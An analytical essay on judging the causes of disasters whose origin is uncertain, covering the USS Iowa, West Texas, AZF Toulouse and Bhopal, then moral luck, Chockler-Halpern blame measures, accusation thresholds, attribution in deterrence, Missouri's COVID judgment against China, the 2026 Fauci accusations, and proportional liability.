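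Sandia estimated a one in six chance that five powder bags picked at random from the ship's supply would include a sensitive one. If the crew had then rammed them at 14 feet per second, the speed meant for shells, the chance of ignition was about one in eleven. The combined chance is about one in 70, or perhaps as high as one in 16. Someone deciding between the explanations has to compare that with the chance that a gun captain would build a bomb and kill himself and 46 shipmates. Powder explosions had killed people in American battleship turrets six times since 1900, and GAO lists an accidental cause for every one.

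The comparison would be decisive only if the ram had been fast, and Sandia could not establish that. The blast could have moved the control handle, so its final position did not show how fast the ram had been. No one discovered why the ram went too far. Senator Sam Nunn said that the first test results would "essentially eviscerate" the Navy's conclusion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GAO's Report to Senate Fails to Back Iowa Blast Theory*. The results disproved the claim that no accident was possible, but GAO reported only that a fast ram was "a possible cause" and warned that the full explanation might never emerge.

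The Navy reopened its inquiry under an officer who had played a large part in the first one and had once commanded the centre that prepared the powder. He again found no accidental cause. In October 1991 Trost's successor, Admiral Frank Kelso, accepted that no one had established a plausible accident, but said the Navy had no evidence of a deliberate act and no "clear and convincing proof" against Hartwig. He offered the family his regrets. Kelso was right to withdraw the accusation without first proving an accident, and families elsewhere should not have to wait for a laboratory to find one before their relatives are cleared.

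The first inquiry had also found that qualified men filled only 13 of the 51 turret positions that required them. The powder bags the crew loaded carried a warning against use with shells of that weight, and the rammer operator had never taken part in a live firing. The Navy insisted that none of this had caused the explosion, but it relied on the same ruling out of accidental causes that it had used to accuse Hartwig. Once Sandia had shown that a careless ram could ignite the powder, the rammer operator's inexperience became a possible cause.

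### The fire at West, Texas

On April 17, 2013, a fire broke out at a fertiliser depot in the city of West, Texas. About 22 minutes after the first report, roughly 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded, killing 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders. A month later the state fire marshal classified the cause as undetermined, according to Insurance Journal (2013). The federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) was still considering three possible causes: the building's 120-volt wiring, the battery of a golf cart parked inside, and arson.

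In May 2016 ATF announced that someone had set the fire. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that ATF had interviewed more than 400 people, run tests at its fire laboratory, and said it had eliminated all viable accidental and natural explanations. ATF had still not identified anyone by the tenth anniversary of the explosion, when it repeated the finding and offered up to $50,000 for information leading to an arrest (ATF, 2023).

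Barab, a writer on workplace safety, objects that ATF has never claimed to have evidence of arson and reached its finding by negative corpus, which means ruling out other causes. ATF may be keeping such evidence back for a trial. But its published reasoning relies on elimination, and the site was poorly suited to that method. The explosion left a crater 93 feet wide. Investigators dug through the debris and reconstructed the electrical system, but in those conditions, failing to find a damaged wire or battery is weak evidence that neither started the fire. On the published evidence, the fire marshal's original classification was better. The arson finding still stands officially, though no court has tested it.

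The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, found neither what ignited the fire nor where it began, according to The Baylor Lariat. In January 2016, when arson was still one of three possibilities, the agency published *West Fertilizer Company Fire and Explosion* (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2016), which instead explains in detail why the fire was so deadly. The company kept the nitrate in plywood bins inside a wooden building with no sprinklers. According to the agency's preliminary findings, the building also held large amounts of seed, which probably made the fire more intense. The volunteer firefighters had never planned for a fire at the depot and probably did not know that the nitrate could explode.

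The depot opened in 1962 among open fields. The city then grew towards it, and by 2013 an apartment complex, a school and a nursing home stood within 630 feet of where the nitrate exploded. The Board counted 19 other places in Texas that stored more than 10,000 pounds of the same material within half a mile of a school, hospital or nursing home.

All of these findings hold whether an arsonist or a golf cart started the fire, and a rule requiring fireproof bins would protect people from arson as well as accidents. But an arson ruling can weaken the findings' effect, because a company or legislator who opposes new rules can describe the disaster as a crime that no storage rule would have prevented. The Texas Tribune (2016) pointed out that the Board can only recommend such rules, not enforce them.

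The search for a culprit also delayed the Board's chemical tests and witness interviews, because ATF and the state fire marshal controlled the site as a crime scene for about four weeks. This is one practical reason to give safety investigators a right to the evidence that is separate from any inquiry into fault.

### The explosion at Toulouse

An ammonium nitrate explosion had also destroyed the AZF fertiliser plant in Toulouse, France, on September 21, 2001, killing 31 people. Even the amount involved is uncertain. The official estimate in the French Ministry of Sustainable Development's *Explosion in the AZF fertilizer plant* (2013) is 20 to 120 tons. Many people feared terrorism because the explosion came ten days after the September 11 attacks. Court-appointed experts instead blamed the accidental mixing of the nitrate with a chlorine compound made elsewhere on the site.

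Prosecutors charged the plant's former manager, Serge Biechlin, and its owner, Grande Paroisse, a subsidiary of the oil company Total. A Toulouse court acquitted both in November 2009, citing "reasonable doubt" because it had no direct proof that they were responsible (Sommazi and Decorse, *Factory Chief Acquitted Over AZF Disaster That Killed 31*, 2009). The judges did not treat the weakness of the terrorism theory as proof of the chemical one.

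An appeal court reversed the acquittals in September 2012. It sentenced Biechlin to three years in prison, two of them suspended, and fined Grande Paroisse €225,000, the maximum, according to The Local. Claims Journal (2012) reported that the court held Biechlin had "created or contributed to the situation" that caused the accident. The presiding judge said Biechlin had known how dangerous the plant's products were and had taken too few precautions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The court rejected claims against Total itself.

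A court that asks who created the dangerous situation needs less evidence about the trigger, but it still needs some. A manager who piles up ammonium nitrate carelessly has contributed to an explosion no matter what sets it off. If his fault was to let workers confuse two kinds of chemical waste, he has contributed only if that waste actually came into contact with the nitrate. The experts' chemistry therefore still mattered to the case, and the defence had reason to attack it. Hecquet (2012), a chemist who testified at the appeal trial, criticised how the court's technical experts had worked, in terms that his own publisher called very harsh.

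France's highest court threw out the convictions in January 2015, according to Bloomberg Law's *French Court Erases Convictions of Total Subsidiary in 2001 Chemical Disaster* (2015). A new trial in Paris ended in 2017 with both defendants convicted again, and the highest court let those verdicts stand in 2019, eighteen years after the explosion. The prosecutors' case had an advantage over the Navy's case against Hartwig because it identified a specific chemical reaction and management failure, and the defence could test each of them in court.

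### Sabotage or a cleaning hose at Bhopal

On the night of December 2, 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a chemical used to make pesticides, at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. The reaction released a cloud of toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The company and its critics agree that water entered the tank but disagree about how.

Indian investigators said that workers had been cleaning nearby pipes with a hose and might have left it running for hours. In March 1985 Union Carbide's investigators suggested that a worker might have mistakenly connected the tank to a water tap instead of the nitrogen supply beside it. A company vice president thought this unlikely, because the connections had different colours and sizes. The chairman, Warren Anderson, would not speculate about sabotage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in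 Bhopal Disaster*.

By that December company executives were saying that so much water could have entered the sealed tank only if someone had put it there on purpose. Srinivas Varadarajan, the head of India's scientific research council, replied that a small amount would have been enough to cause the reaction, and that Union Carbide "does not even know its own chemistry", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide’s Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*. If he was right, the company had ruled out accidental leaks by assuming that the reaction needed more water than it did.

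In 1988 Ashok Kalelkar, a consultant, presented a fuller version at a conference in London. He argued that a disgruntled worker had removed a pressure gauge from the tank and attached a hose, intending only to spoil a batch of chemicals. CrimeTalk points out that Kalelkar, though billed as independent, had been on Union Carbide's own team. He may still have been right, but a company with a lot of money at stake had helped choose which explanations to exclude, so outsiders needed to repeat the work.

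There are serious objections to the cleaning theory as well. The water pressure may have been too low, closed valves stood in the way, and the connecting pipe was dry at its lowest point when investigators drilled into it two months later. Defenders of the theory answer that nobody knows which valves the workers had opened, and that the heat of the reaction or leaking joints could have emptied the pipe, so the dry pipe is weak evidence against the theory. Even if the cleaning theory is false, that doesn't prove sabotage, because a mistaken connection at the tank would also explain the water.

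The civil case ended before any court tried the question of sabotage. Union Carbide agreed in 1989 to pay $470 million in compensation under a settlement that India's Supreme Court approved. The court later told the government to distribute the money at once and allowed criminal cases against executives, including Anderson, to proceed, according to the United Nations University. Sabotage might not have been a defence to the civil claims, because the court had already announced that hazardous industries were absolutely liable. The settlement neither confirmed nor rejected the accusation, which remained the company's explanation.

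The plant had a refrigeration system to keep the chemical cold, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it, but these did not protect the city. The sabotage theory does not explain why they failed. If Kalelkar was right about the worker's motive, a man trying to ruin one batch of chemicals was able to kill thousands of people, and the company was accountable for that regardless of who he was.

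### A checklist

Someone judging an accusation of this kind can work through the following checks:

1. Set aside the exclusions and see what evidence is left. It should be something that the accused cause would produce and an innocent explanation would not, so compare it with samples from places where nothing happened.
2. Find out who wrote the list of possible causes, and leave some probability for causes that nobody has thought of.
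3. Check how the investigators excluded each alternative. A test counts only if it used realistic materials and would have detected the cause had it been present.
4. Allow for what the disaster destroyed. A missing trace means little if the trace would not have survived.
5. Compare the accused act with the accidents on the list by how often each has happened before.
6. Ask what the accuser would have to pay or admit if the accusation failed. If the answer is a lot, someone independent should repeat the exclusions.
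7. If two explanations remain, or none does, record the cause as undetermined and name no one as its author.

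## Deciding what people can be blamed for when the cause is unknown

When investigators cannot name the author of a disaster, it can seem that nobody deserves blame for it. Step by step, the argument is:

1. A person deserves blame for a disaster only if their conduct helped to cause it.
2. Nobody should blame a person for something without showing that the person did it.
3. If the origin of a disaster is unknown, nobody can show whose conduct helped to cause it.
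4. So if the origin is unknown, nobody should blame anyone.

Even when the origin of a disaster is unknown, some people's part in it can be clear. Not knowing what set the ceiling on fire at the Cocoanut Grove is a reason not to blame the busboy, but it doesn't excuse the club's owner, whose locked exits helped to kill people however the fire started.

Demanding proof is reasonable, but requiring certainty would make it impossible to blame anyone. An accuser needs more evidence when a mistaken accusation would do more harm.

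The argument also wrongly treats blame for the disaster as the only kind of blame. A man who drives home drunk on an empty road deserves blame for driving drunk, even though he killed nobody.

### Two careless laboratories

Suppose two laboratories in one city study the same dangerous virus. Both skip the same filter checks to save the same small amount of money, and each runs a 1 percent chance of a leak that year. The virus leaks from one laboratory and kills 10,000 people. Most people would blame that laboratory far more than the other, although the two differed only in luck.

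The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams named this problem "moral luck" in papers from 1976. Nagel pointed out that we think people deserve blame only for what they control, yet we blame a drunk driver who kills a pedestrian much more than one who swerves onto an empty pavement. He thought we could not simply give up either attitude. Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels a kind of regret that no bystander feels, and we would think less of him if he got over it too easily.

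One reply is that bad outcomes matter only as evidence of carelessness. Suppose half of all laboratories are careful, with a 0.1 percent chance of a leak, and half are careless, with a 1 percent chance. If all we know about a laboratory is that it leaked, the probability that it was careless is 91 percent. But if inspectors already know that two laboratories skipped the same checks, and only one leaked, they learn nothing from the leak about how careless either one was, and blaming the leaking laboratory more would mean blaming it for bad luck.

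Critics can decide what to do when the source of the leak is unknown without settling this dispute. If luck makes no difference to blame, both laboratories deserve the same amount, whichever one leaked. If luck does make a difference, both still deserve blame for their carelessness, and the one that leaked deserves more. Critics should withhold that extra blame because nobody knows which laboratory it was.

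Each laboratory still took a serious risk to save a little money. Its 1 percent chance of killing 10,000 people amounts to 100 deaths on average.

### What people can be blamed for anyway

Taking an unjustified risk is wrong whether or not it ends badly. To judge whether a risk was justified, a critic needs to know how likely and how serious the harm looked at the time, what benefit was sought, and whether there was a safer way to get it. Someone who thinks COVID-19 probably came from the market can still condemn the Wuhan Institute of Virology for studying SARS-like viruses at the second-lowest safety level despite warnings.

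Neglecting precautions is easier to prove, because there is often a written rule or an ignored warning. But almost any large workplace has lapses, and investigators usually look for them only where a disaster has happened. A fair critic would compare the site with similar ones that had no accident. If most of them were just as bad, the managers are still at fault, but so are the regulators who tolerated such lapses everywhere.

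Concealment is a separate wrong, committed after the event. Soviet officials wronged the families in Sverdlovsk by taking away the hospital files, even if contaminated meat did cause the outbreak. A critic has to show that the officials knew what they were hiding and had a duty to disclose it.

People can also deserve blame for responding badly to a disaster, whatever its origin. An official who delays a warning for three weeks has done wrong even if nobody can say how many people an earlier warning would have saved. But blaming the official for deaths requires an estimate of that number.

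### Measuring responsibility and blame

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, tried to put numbers on some of these distinctions. They define an act's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the act. If the act did not cause the outcome at all, its responsibility is zero.

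Suppose a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5. Any one of the six could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch before any one voter could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

Blame depends on what a person knew before acting, whereas responsibility depends on what actually happened. The degree of blame is the average of the act's responsibility across the situations the person considered possible, weighted by how probable the person thought each one was. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle without knowing what Billy is doing, and she thinks four situations are equally likely. If the bottle is already broken, her responsibility is 0. If her rock and Billy's hit it together, her responsibility is 1/2. In the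 other two situations, her rock hits first or Billy doesn't throw, and her responsibility is 1. Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8.

Chockler and Halpern's best-known example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One rifle holds live bullets and the other nine hold blanks, and nobody knows which is which. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each rifle was equally likely to be the loaded one, each man's degree of blame is 1/10, which can be worked out without examining the rifles.

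In Chockler and Halpern's calculation, a marksman who is wrongly certain that he has a blank has a degree of blame of 0, even if he fires the fatal shot. They therefore also allow the calculation to use what a person should have known. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's well-documented side effects is blameless given what he actually believed, but not given what he should have believed.

The result of the calculation depends heavily on whether it uses knowledge from before or after the event. Before the leak, each of the two careless laboratories should have expected a 1 percent chance of causing an outbreak, so each has a degree of blame of about 0.01. After the outbreak, someone who knows only that one of them leaked would put the figure at 1/2 for each. The earlier figure measures how badly each laboratory behaved. The later one measures how strongly to suspect it, so an accuser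 who quotes that figure as a measure of wrongdoing is mistaken.

Chockler and Halpern say the measure leaves out people's intentions and the other actions open to them, which both matter to moral blame. An executioner and a murderer would score the same. The measure also ignores the size of each contribution. If one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses under more than 999 pounds, each has a responsibility of 1, because removing either load would have prevented the collapse. Chockler and Halpern suggest giving contributions weights, but under their weighted formula an act still scores 1 if the outcome would not have happened without it.

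The scores add up to 1 for the firing squad but 11/6 for the unanimous election, so they are not shares of a fixed total. If all ten marksmen knowingly fired live bullets that struck at the same moment, each would again score 1/10, because nine others would have had to hold fire for one man's shot to matter. Yet most people would blame a man who knowingly fired a live bullet more than one who had probably fired a blank. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) instead defines the blameworthiness of the whole group first and then apportions it among the members.

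The result also depends on how the analyst describes the situation. Treating ten of the eleven voters as a single bloc raises the remaining voter's responsibility from 1/6 to 1/2. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, considers this sensitivity an advantage because it makes people argue about which model fits the world better. But after an unexplained disaster, often nobody can establish which model fits better. The measure is most useful for checking whether an accuser has confused what someone did with what that person could have known.

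### When to accuse someone in public

Someone deciding whether to name a suspect can make two mistakes. They can accuse an innocent party or fail to accuse a guilty one. Let p be the probability that the suspect is guilty. Accusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false accusation, and staying silent has an expected cost of p times the cost of a missed one. Accusing is the better choice when

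p > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed one)

Suppose a health ministry thinks there is a 75 percent chance that a particular laboratory caused an outbreak. The laboratory's staff would lose their careers and might face threats if accused, so the ministry judges a false accusation to be nine times as bad as a missed one. It should therefore accuse the laboratory only if the chance is above 90 percent, and 75 percent is too low. If a missed accusation counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 2.25 units from accusing and 0.75 from staying silent.

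The ministry could also close the laboratory for an inspection without saying that the laboratory caused anything. If leaving a dangerous laboratory open is four times as bad as closing a safe one, closing it is justified once the probability that it is dangerous passes 20 percent, so the ministry should close it at once.

Accusers often overstate the harm of staying silent by counting every benefit of preventing another disaster. They should count only what the accusation itself would achieve. If an inspection or a new rule would prevent the next leak just as well, staying silent does much less harm than it seems to, and the threshold for accusing someone rises.

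The Navy's case against Clayton Hartwig, the gun captain of the USS Iowa, looks even worse by this standard. The head of the Navy named him as the most likely culprit, but the most likely of several suspects can have a probability well below 50 percent. Because Hartwig was dead, accusing him could not prevent a repeat or lead to a trial, but his family had to live with the accusation. Accusing him falsely would therefore do far more harm than failing to accuse him if he was guilty.

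An accuser should also check whether the probability is reliable enough to compare with the threshold. If informed people put it anywhere from 60 to 95 percent and the threshold is 90, it is worth waiting for more evidence. The probability must also be for the specific accusation being made. If someone gave a laboratory origin for COVID-19 a 25 percent chance, and all of that chance fell on the Wuhan institute, they should accuse the institute only if a missed accusation were more than three times as bad as a false one. Part of the 25 percent may belong to other laboratories, which would raise the required ratio.

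### Accusing a state

Governments also face the problem that their rules for accusing others affect how those others behave. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) modeled this in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, with cyberattacks in mind.

The model has several potential attackers and one defender. At most one attacker, picked at random, gets a chance to strike and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees an imperfect signal of who attacked, such as the location of a server or the style of the malicious code, so it may miss an attack, see one that never happened, or blame the wrong party. Finally, it decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

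The loss from retaliating against an innocent party is set at 1, and the benefit of any retaliation at y, which is less than 1. The defender therefore gains y if it hits the guilty attacker and loses 1 − y if it hits an innocent party, so it retaliates when the probability of guilt is above 1 − y. This is the same as the accusation threshold, with 1 − y as the loss from a false accusation and y as the loss from a missed one.

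The main finding is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others attack more often too, because the defender suspects them less. Suppose the evidence after an attack fits states A and B equally well, and each would attack in 20 percent of its opportunities. The defender suspects them equally. If A starts attacking in 60 percent of its opportunities, the defender's suspicion of A rises to 75 percent and its suspicion of B falls to 25 percent. B now runs less risk of retaliation, so it attacks more often.

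This does not escalate without limit, because suspicion is relative. If every attacker attacked twice as often, the defender would suspect each of them about as much as before. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model has only one equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody would gain by changing their own strategy.

They also find that better attribution does not always improve deterrence. Reducing false alarms helps, and so does detecting more attacks if the attackers remain just as easy to identify. But detecting more attacks whose attackers are hard to identify can weaken deterrence, and so can seeking too much certainty.

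A forensic test that can prove guilt may also help a guilty attacker escape retaliation, as an invented example shows. A defender retaliates whenever it is more than 60 percent sure who attacked it. It is 70 percent sure, so it would retaliate. It then acquires a test that proves guilt in 40 percent of the cases where the suspect is guilty and otherwise finds nothing. When the test finds nothing, the probability of guilt drops to 58 percent and the defender holds back. A guilty attacker, who would have faced certain retaliation without the test, now escapes it 60 percent of the time.

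A defender can avoid this by committing in advance to a policy on retaliation. The best policy threatens more retaliation against adversaries who respond most to threats or whose attacks are easy to trace, rather than in every case. It may be milder after attacks where it is very unclear who was responsible.

Attackers are also most tempted to impersonate aggressive states. Two cases illustrate the model, though they do not test it. American authorities said that Russian military hackers used North Korean internet addresses when they attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics. In 1998 the United States first blamed Iraq for break-ins to military computers, but the intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

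The model applies only partly to disasters such as pandemics, because nobody decides to have an accident, though governments do decide how much to spend on laboratory safety and whether to report a leak. If one country is notorious for hiding accidents, others can expect suspicion to fall on it and may take less care themselves, especially if governments always accuse that country.

### Missouri v. China

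The US state of Missouri has so far won the largest judgment against a foreign government of any case in this report, without proving where COVID-19 came from.

Missouri sued China, the Chinese Communist Party, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and six other bodies in April 2020. Three of its four claims concerned the virus itself, including one that the defendants had let it spread. The fourth accused them of hoarding masks, gloves and other protective equipment.

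American law generally shields foreign states from lawsuits, except over commercial activity. *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit* (Dodge, 2025) reports that a federal appeals court held that this immunity barred all of Missouri's claims except the one accusing China of hoarding masks, because private companies can also buy up masks. Just before the trial, Missouri changed the legal basis of that claim from negligence-style state law to antitrust law, which forbids monopolies.

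China did not appear in court, and in March 2025 Judge Stephen Limbaugh entered a default judgment of $24,488,825,457. He accepted an estimate that hoarding would cost Missouri $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051, added about $123 million for extra spending on equipment, and tripled the total, as antitrust law allows.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum and Judgment* (2025) describes federal agencies as "divided" on the virus's origin. Judge Limbaugh held that under either theory the defendants knew the virus existed and was contagious long before the rest of the world did. He was right that the claim did not depend on the origin, but neither theory establishes what officials knew; a spillover at the market, for example, could have surprised them.

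His better evidence was that two hospitals in Wuhan were quarantining staff who might have caught the virus by December 25, 2019, yet six days later officials announced that they had found no obvious signs of spread between people. He also relied on the illnesses among the institute's researchers, which American intelligence agencies had found to support neither hypothesis about the origin. Nobody was in court to point this out, and he treated Missouri's evidence as uncontested.

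Dodge, a law professor, objects that the judgment treats nine defendants as one. Local officials may have known that the virus was contagious and hidden this from Beijing, and nothing showed that the Wuhan institute had hoarded masks. He adds that the opinion does not discuss causation. Missouri was among the last states to order people to stay at home, and it is very hard to separate the effect of this on its economy from the effect of a mask shortage. Dropping the question of origin removed one causal problem, but the damages still depended on how much harm the mask shortage had caused.

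Dodge thinks Missouri is very unlikely to collect anything, because immunity also protects most of the defendants' property. In November 2025 the state asked the State Department to notify China that it would pursue Chinese government assets. *Missouri is trying to collect on a $25 billion court judgment* (Hollingsworth, 2025) reports that the next month Missouri's attorney general, Catherine Hanaway, announced that China had sued in a Wuhan court for a public apology and the equivalent of $50.5 billion. The complaint accuses Missouri and two of its former attorneys general of spreading disinformation that damaged China's reputation. Hanaway called the suit a stalling tactic. A Chinese embassy spokesman said he did not know the details of the new case but called Missouri's suit politically motivated.

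Each side can now cite a lawsuit in its own courts, and neither case is likely to produce evidence about the origin. China avoided having to hand over documents by not taking part in the American trial.

### The American accusations of 2026

Anthony Fauci led the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which funds medical research, until December 2022. On June 18, 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released a set of documents along with accusations against him. Her office alleged that he had directed American money to the research that caused the pandemic, manipulated the intelligence agencies' assessments of the pandemic's origin, and lied to Congress in 2024 when he denied under oath that he had taken part in discussions with intelligence officials about viral research.

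Only the allegation about funding requires knowing the origin, and the released documents do not establish that origin. ODNI's *Document Index* (2026) begins with a May 2020 report from a government laboratory on conditions at the Wuhan institute. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe*, the report argued that the institute had the capabilities and research activities necessary for a laboratory origin. That makes an accident possible but does not show that one happened. Robert Garry, a virologist at Tulane University, told Michigan Public (2026) that there was "no actual evidence" for the theory that American funds had helped create the virus, and that nobody had held a close enough precursor.

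In July, Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, published more than 1,000 pages of Fauci's private diary and summoned him to a hearing on July 29. Paul (2026) said in *Opening Statement of Chairman Rand Paul* that Fauci had promoted a natural origin in public while privately aware of "a mountain of evidence" for a laboratory one. He has also accused federal agencies of still concealing information.

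This is an allegation of concealment, so we can test it without knowing where the virus came from, by comparing what Fauci wrote in his diary with what he said publicly at about the same time. Tuquero (2026), in *Did Fauci’s private diary entries contradict his public stances on lab leak*, made this comparison and found that the two largely agreed. On January 26, 2020, Fauci wrote that the market had amplified the outbreak but was not its source. Paul left out the rest of the entry, in which Fauci added that the virus had jumped from animals to people somewhere. Three weeks later, Fauci told a newspaper much the same.

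On February 1, Fauci wrote in his diary that nine of the eleven scientists on a conference call thought deliberate insertion of genetic material was possible, which the public did not hear at the time. By April he was publicly citing a study that favoured a natural origin. Michigan Public's *Anthony Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment in Rand Paul Senate hearing* (2026) reports that scientists who spoke to NPR saw ordinary scientific questioning in the diary. In a later entry Fauci wrote that he was almost certain of a natural origin but kept an open mind about a leak. Critics can fairly say that he should have told the public how unsure scientists were in early February, but that is a much less serious charge than hiding a large amount of evidence.

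Paul (2026) also says that, beginning in 2009, Fauci spent nearly eleven years telling people to delete sensitive emails after reading them. If this broke the rules on government records, Fauci deserves blame for it whatever the origin of the virus. But a habit that began ten years before the pandemic is weak evidence that he was hiding something about COVID-19.

Fauci had called the accusation that he lied about the origin "preposterous" at earlier hearings, according to Fortune (2026). This time he refused to answer, invoking the Fifth Amendment, which protects people from having to incriminate themselves. Paul counted 111 refusals and ruled that the protection did not apply, and on August 6 the committee voted to hold Fauci in contempt of Congress. Fauci said he was following the advice of his lawyers, who had accused Paul in writing of being fixated on a prosecution for "imaginary crimes".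 An innocent man whose lawyers believed this would probably have kept quiet too, so Fauci's silence is weak evidence of guilt.

The allegation that Fauci lied under oath in 2024 should be the easiest to settle. Settling it requires the transcript, a record of his dealings with intelligence officials, and evidence that he knew his answer was false, none of which depends on how the pandemic began.

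## Dividing damages by the probability of having caused the harm

In an ordinary civil claim, the claimant must show that the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. Under this threshold rule, a claimant who shows a 51 percent chance recovers the whole loss, while one who shows a 49 percent chance recovers nothing. After a disaster of unknown origin, victims often recover nothing, because no party is more than 50 percent likely to have caused the harm. The main alternative is proportional liability, under which a party pays the loss multiplied by the probability that it caused the loss.

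The two approaches led to different results for a thirteen-year-old English boy who fell out of a tree and injured his hip. His hospital missed the injury for five days, and the joint never recovered. There was a 75 percent chance that the fall had already done too much damage for prompt treatment to help. The trial judge awarded the boy a quarter of his damages, but in 1987 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, gave him nothing, as the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011) recounts. The Lords reasoned that the hip either could or could not have been saved when he arrived at the hospital, and that it probably could not have been.

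### Calculating the probability of causation

When a disease or accident has a known background rate, the probability that an exposure caused a particular case is

probability of causation = (risk with the exposure − risk without it) / risk with the exposure

Suppose a disease affects 10 in every 1,000 people, but 15 in every 1,000 who work with a certain solvent. Of those 15 workers, 10 would have fallen ill anyway and 5 would not. Nobody can tell which workers are which, so the chance that the solvent caused any one worker's disease is 5 in 15, or 33 percent. If the solvent doubled the risk to 20 in 1,000, it would account for 10 of the 20 cases, or exactly 50 percent. Under the threshold rule, a claimant with only figures like these can therefore win only if the exposure more than doubled the risk, a requirement lawyers call the doubling test.

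The probability of causation has to be calculated among the workers who fell ill, because the claimant is one of them. Lord Salmon, a judge in the House of Lords, overlooked this in 1973. He imagined one employer who raises his workers' risk of a skin disease from 52 to 90 percent by failing to provide showers, and another who raises it from 48 to 60 percent. He thought the threshold rule would clear the first, because a worker would probably have caught the disease anyway, but hold the second liable, and he concluded that these results made no sense. Among the sick workers, the probability of causation is 38/90, or 42 percent, for the first employer and 12/60, or 20 percent, for the second, so the threshold rule clears both. Lord Salmon still had reason to complain, since the first employer has given the disease to 38 extra workers in every hundred and pays none of them.

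The formula holds only if the exposure never protects anyone. Suppose 40 people in 1,000 fall ill without a drug and 50 with it. By the formula, the drug caused 10 of the 50 cases, or 20 percent. But if the drug protected 10 of the original 40 and made 20 other people ill, it caused 20 of the 50 cases, or 40 percent. The formula also misses people who would have fallen ill eventually but did so years earlier because of the exposure.

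The claimant must also resemble the people in the study, and the study must be reliable. If researchers estimate that an exposure multiplies a risk by 2.2, but their data fit anything from 1.4 to 3.5, the probability of causation could be anywhere from 29 to 71 percent. Lord Phillips, who gave the main judgment in *Sienkiewicz*, called a figure just over 2 a "tenuous" basis for deciding what caused someone's disease. The Supreme Court of Texas accepted in 1997 that studies showing more than a doubling of risk could help to prove causation, but it refused to treat a doubling as a decisive test.

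### The blue bus

In what lawyers call the blue bus case, a bus runs someone over at night, and the victim can't say what colour it was. One company's blue buses make up 75 percent of the buses in town, and another company's yellow buses make up the rest. The chance that a blue bus did it seems to be 75 percent, yet many judges would refuse to make the blue company pay on this evidence alone. The judges in *Sienkiewicz* discussed a version with three blue taxis and one yellow one.

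Lord Phillips objected that a company's share of the taxis does not measure its share of the danger. The companies' accident records and the quality of their drivers would be better guides. This is a good reason to doubt the 75 percent figure, but the puzzle remains if both companies' drivers are equally careless. Lord Mance objected more generally that the law should not treat people, or even companies, as statistics.

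The likelihood ratio makes the objection more exact. The blue company would own 75 percent of the buses whichever company's bus had hit the victim, so the figure sets the starting odds but is not evidence left by the accident. A dent in a blue bus, or a witness who saw one nearby, would be more likely if a blue bus had hit the victim. Lord Rodger would have required some such evidence, because he thought statistics alone could show only what usually happens.

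Courts listen to witnesses, though, and a witness who identifies colours correctly three times out of four is also only 75 percent reliable. Lady Hale pointed out that judges rely on their own hunches about how people behave, and she thought well-researched statistics were at least as useful.

The best reason for caution is that, if a 75 percent probability were enough for liability, the blue company would pay for every accident involving an unidentified bus and the yellow company would pay for none, however badly its drivers drove. Proportional liability would avoid this by charging the blue company 75 percent of each loss and the yellow company 25 percent.

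### Shavell's example

*Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983) works out how these rules affect a party deciding whether to take up a risky activity. In its example, an accident costs 1,000. An accident has a 10 percent chance of happening naturally, whatever anybody does, and the party's activity adds 30 percentage points. The activity therefore costs other people 300 on average, and the party should go ahead only if the activity is worth more than 300 to them. The example assumes strict liability, so nobody has to prove carelessness.

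Some accidents clearly have one cause or the other, and the rest are ambiguous. Shavell varied which accidents look ambiguous:

| | Most of the party's accidents look ambiguous | Most of the party's accidents are clearly its own |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the party's accidents that look ambiguous | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| Share of nature's accidents that look ambiguous | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Chance of an accident that is clearly the party's | 10% | 24% |
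| Chance of an ambiguous accident that the party caused | 20% | 6% |
| Chance of an ambiguous accident that nature caused | 5% | 7.5% |
| Probability of causation in an ambiguous accident | 80% | 44.4% |
| Expected liability under a 50 percent threshold | 350 | 240 |
| Expected liability under proportional liability | 300 | 300 |

When the probability of causation is 80 percent, the threshold rule makes the party pay for every ambiguous accident, including those with natural causes. It pays 1,000 with a probability of 10 + 20 + 5 = 35 percent, or 350 on average. When the probability of causation is 44.4 percent, the party pays for none of the ambiguous accidents, so it pays 24 percent of 1,000, or 240, on average.

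Under proportional liability, the party pays 800 for each ambiguous accident in the first situation. Its expected liability is 25 percent of 800 plus 10 percent of 1,000, which is 300. In the second situation, it pays 444.40 for each ambiguous accident, and its expected liability is 240 plus 13.5 percent of 444.40, which is again 300.

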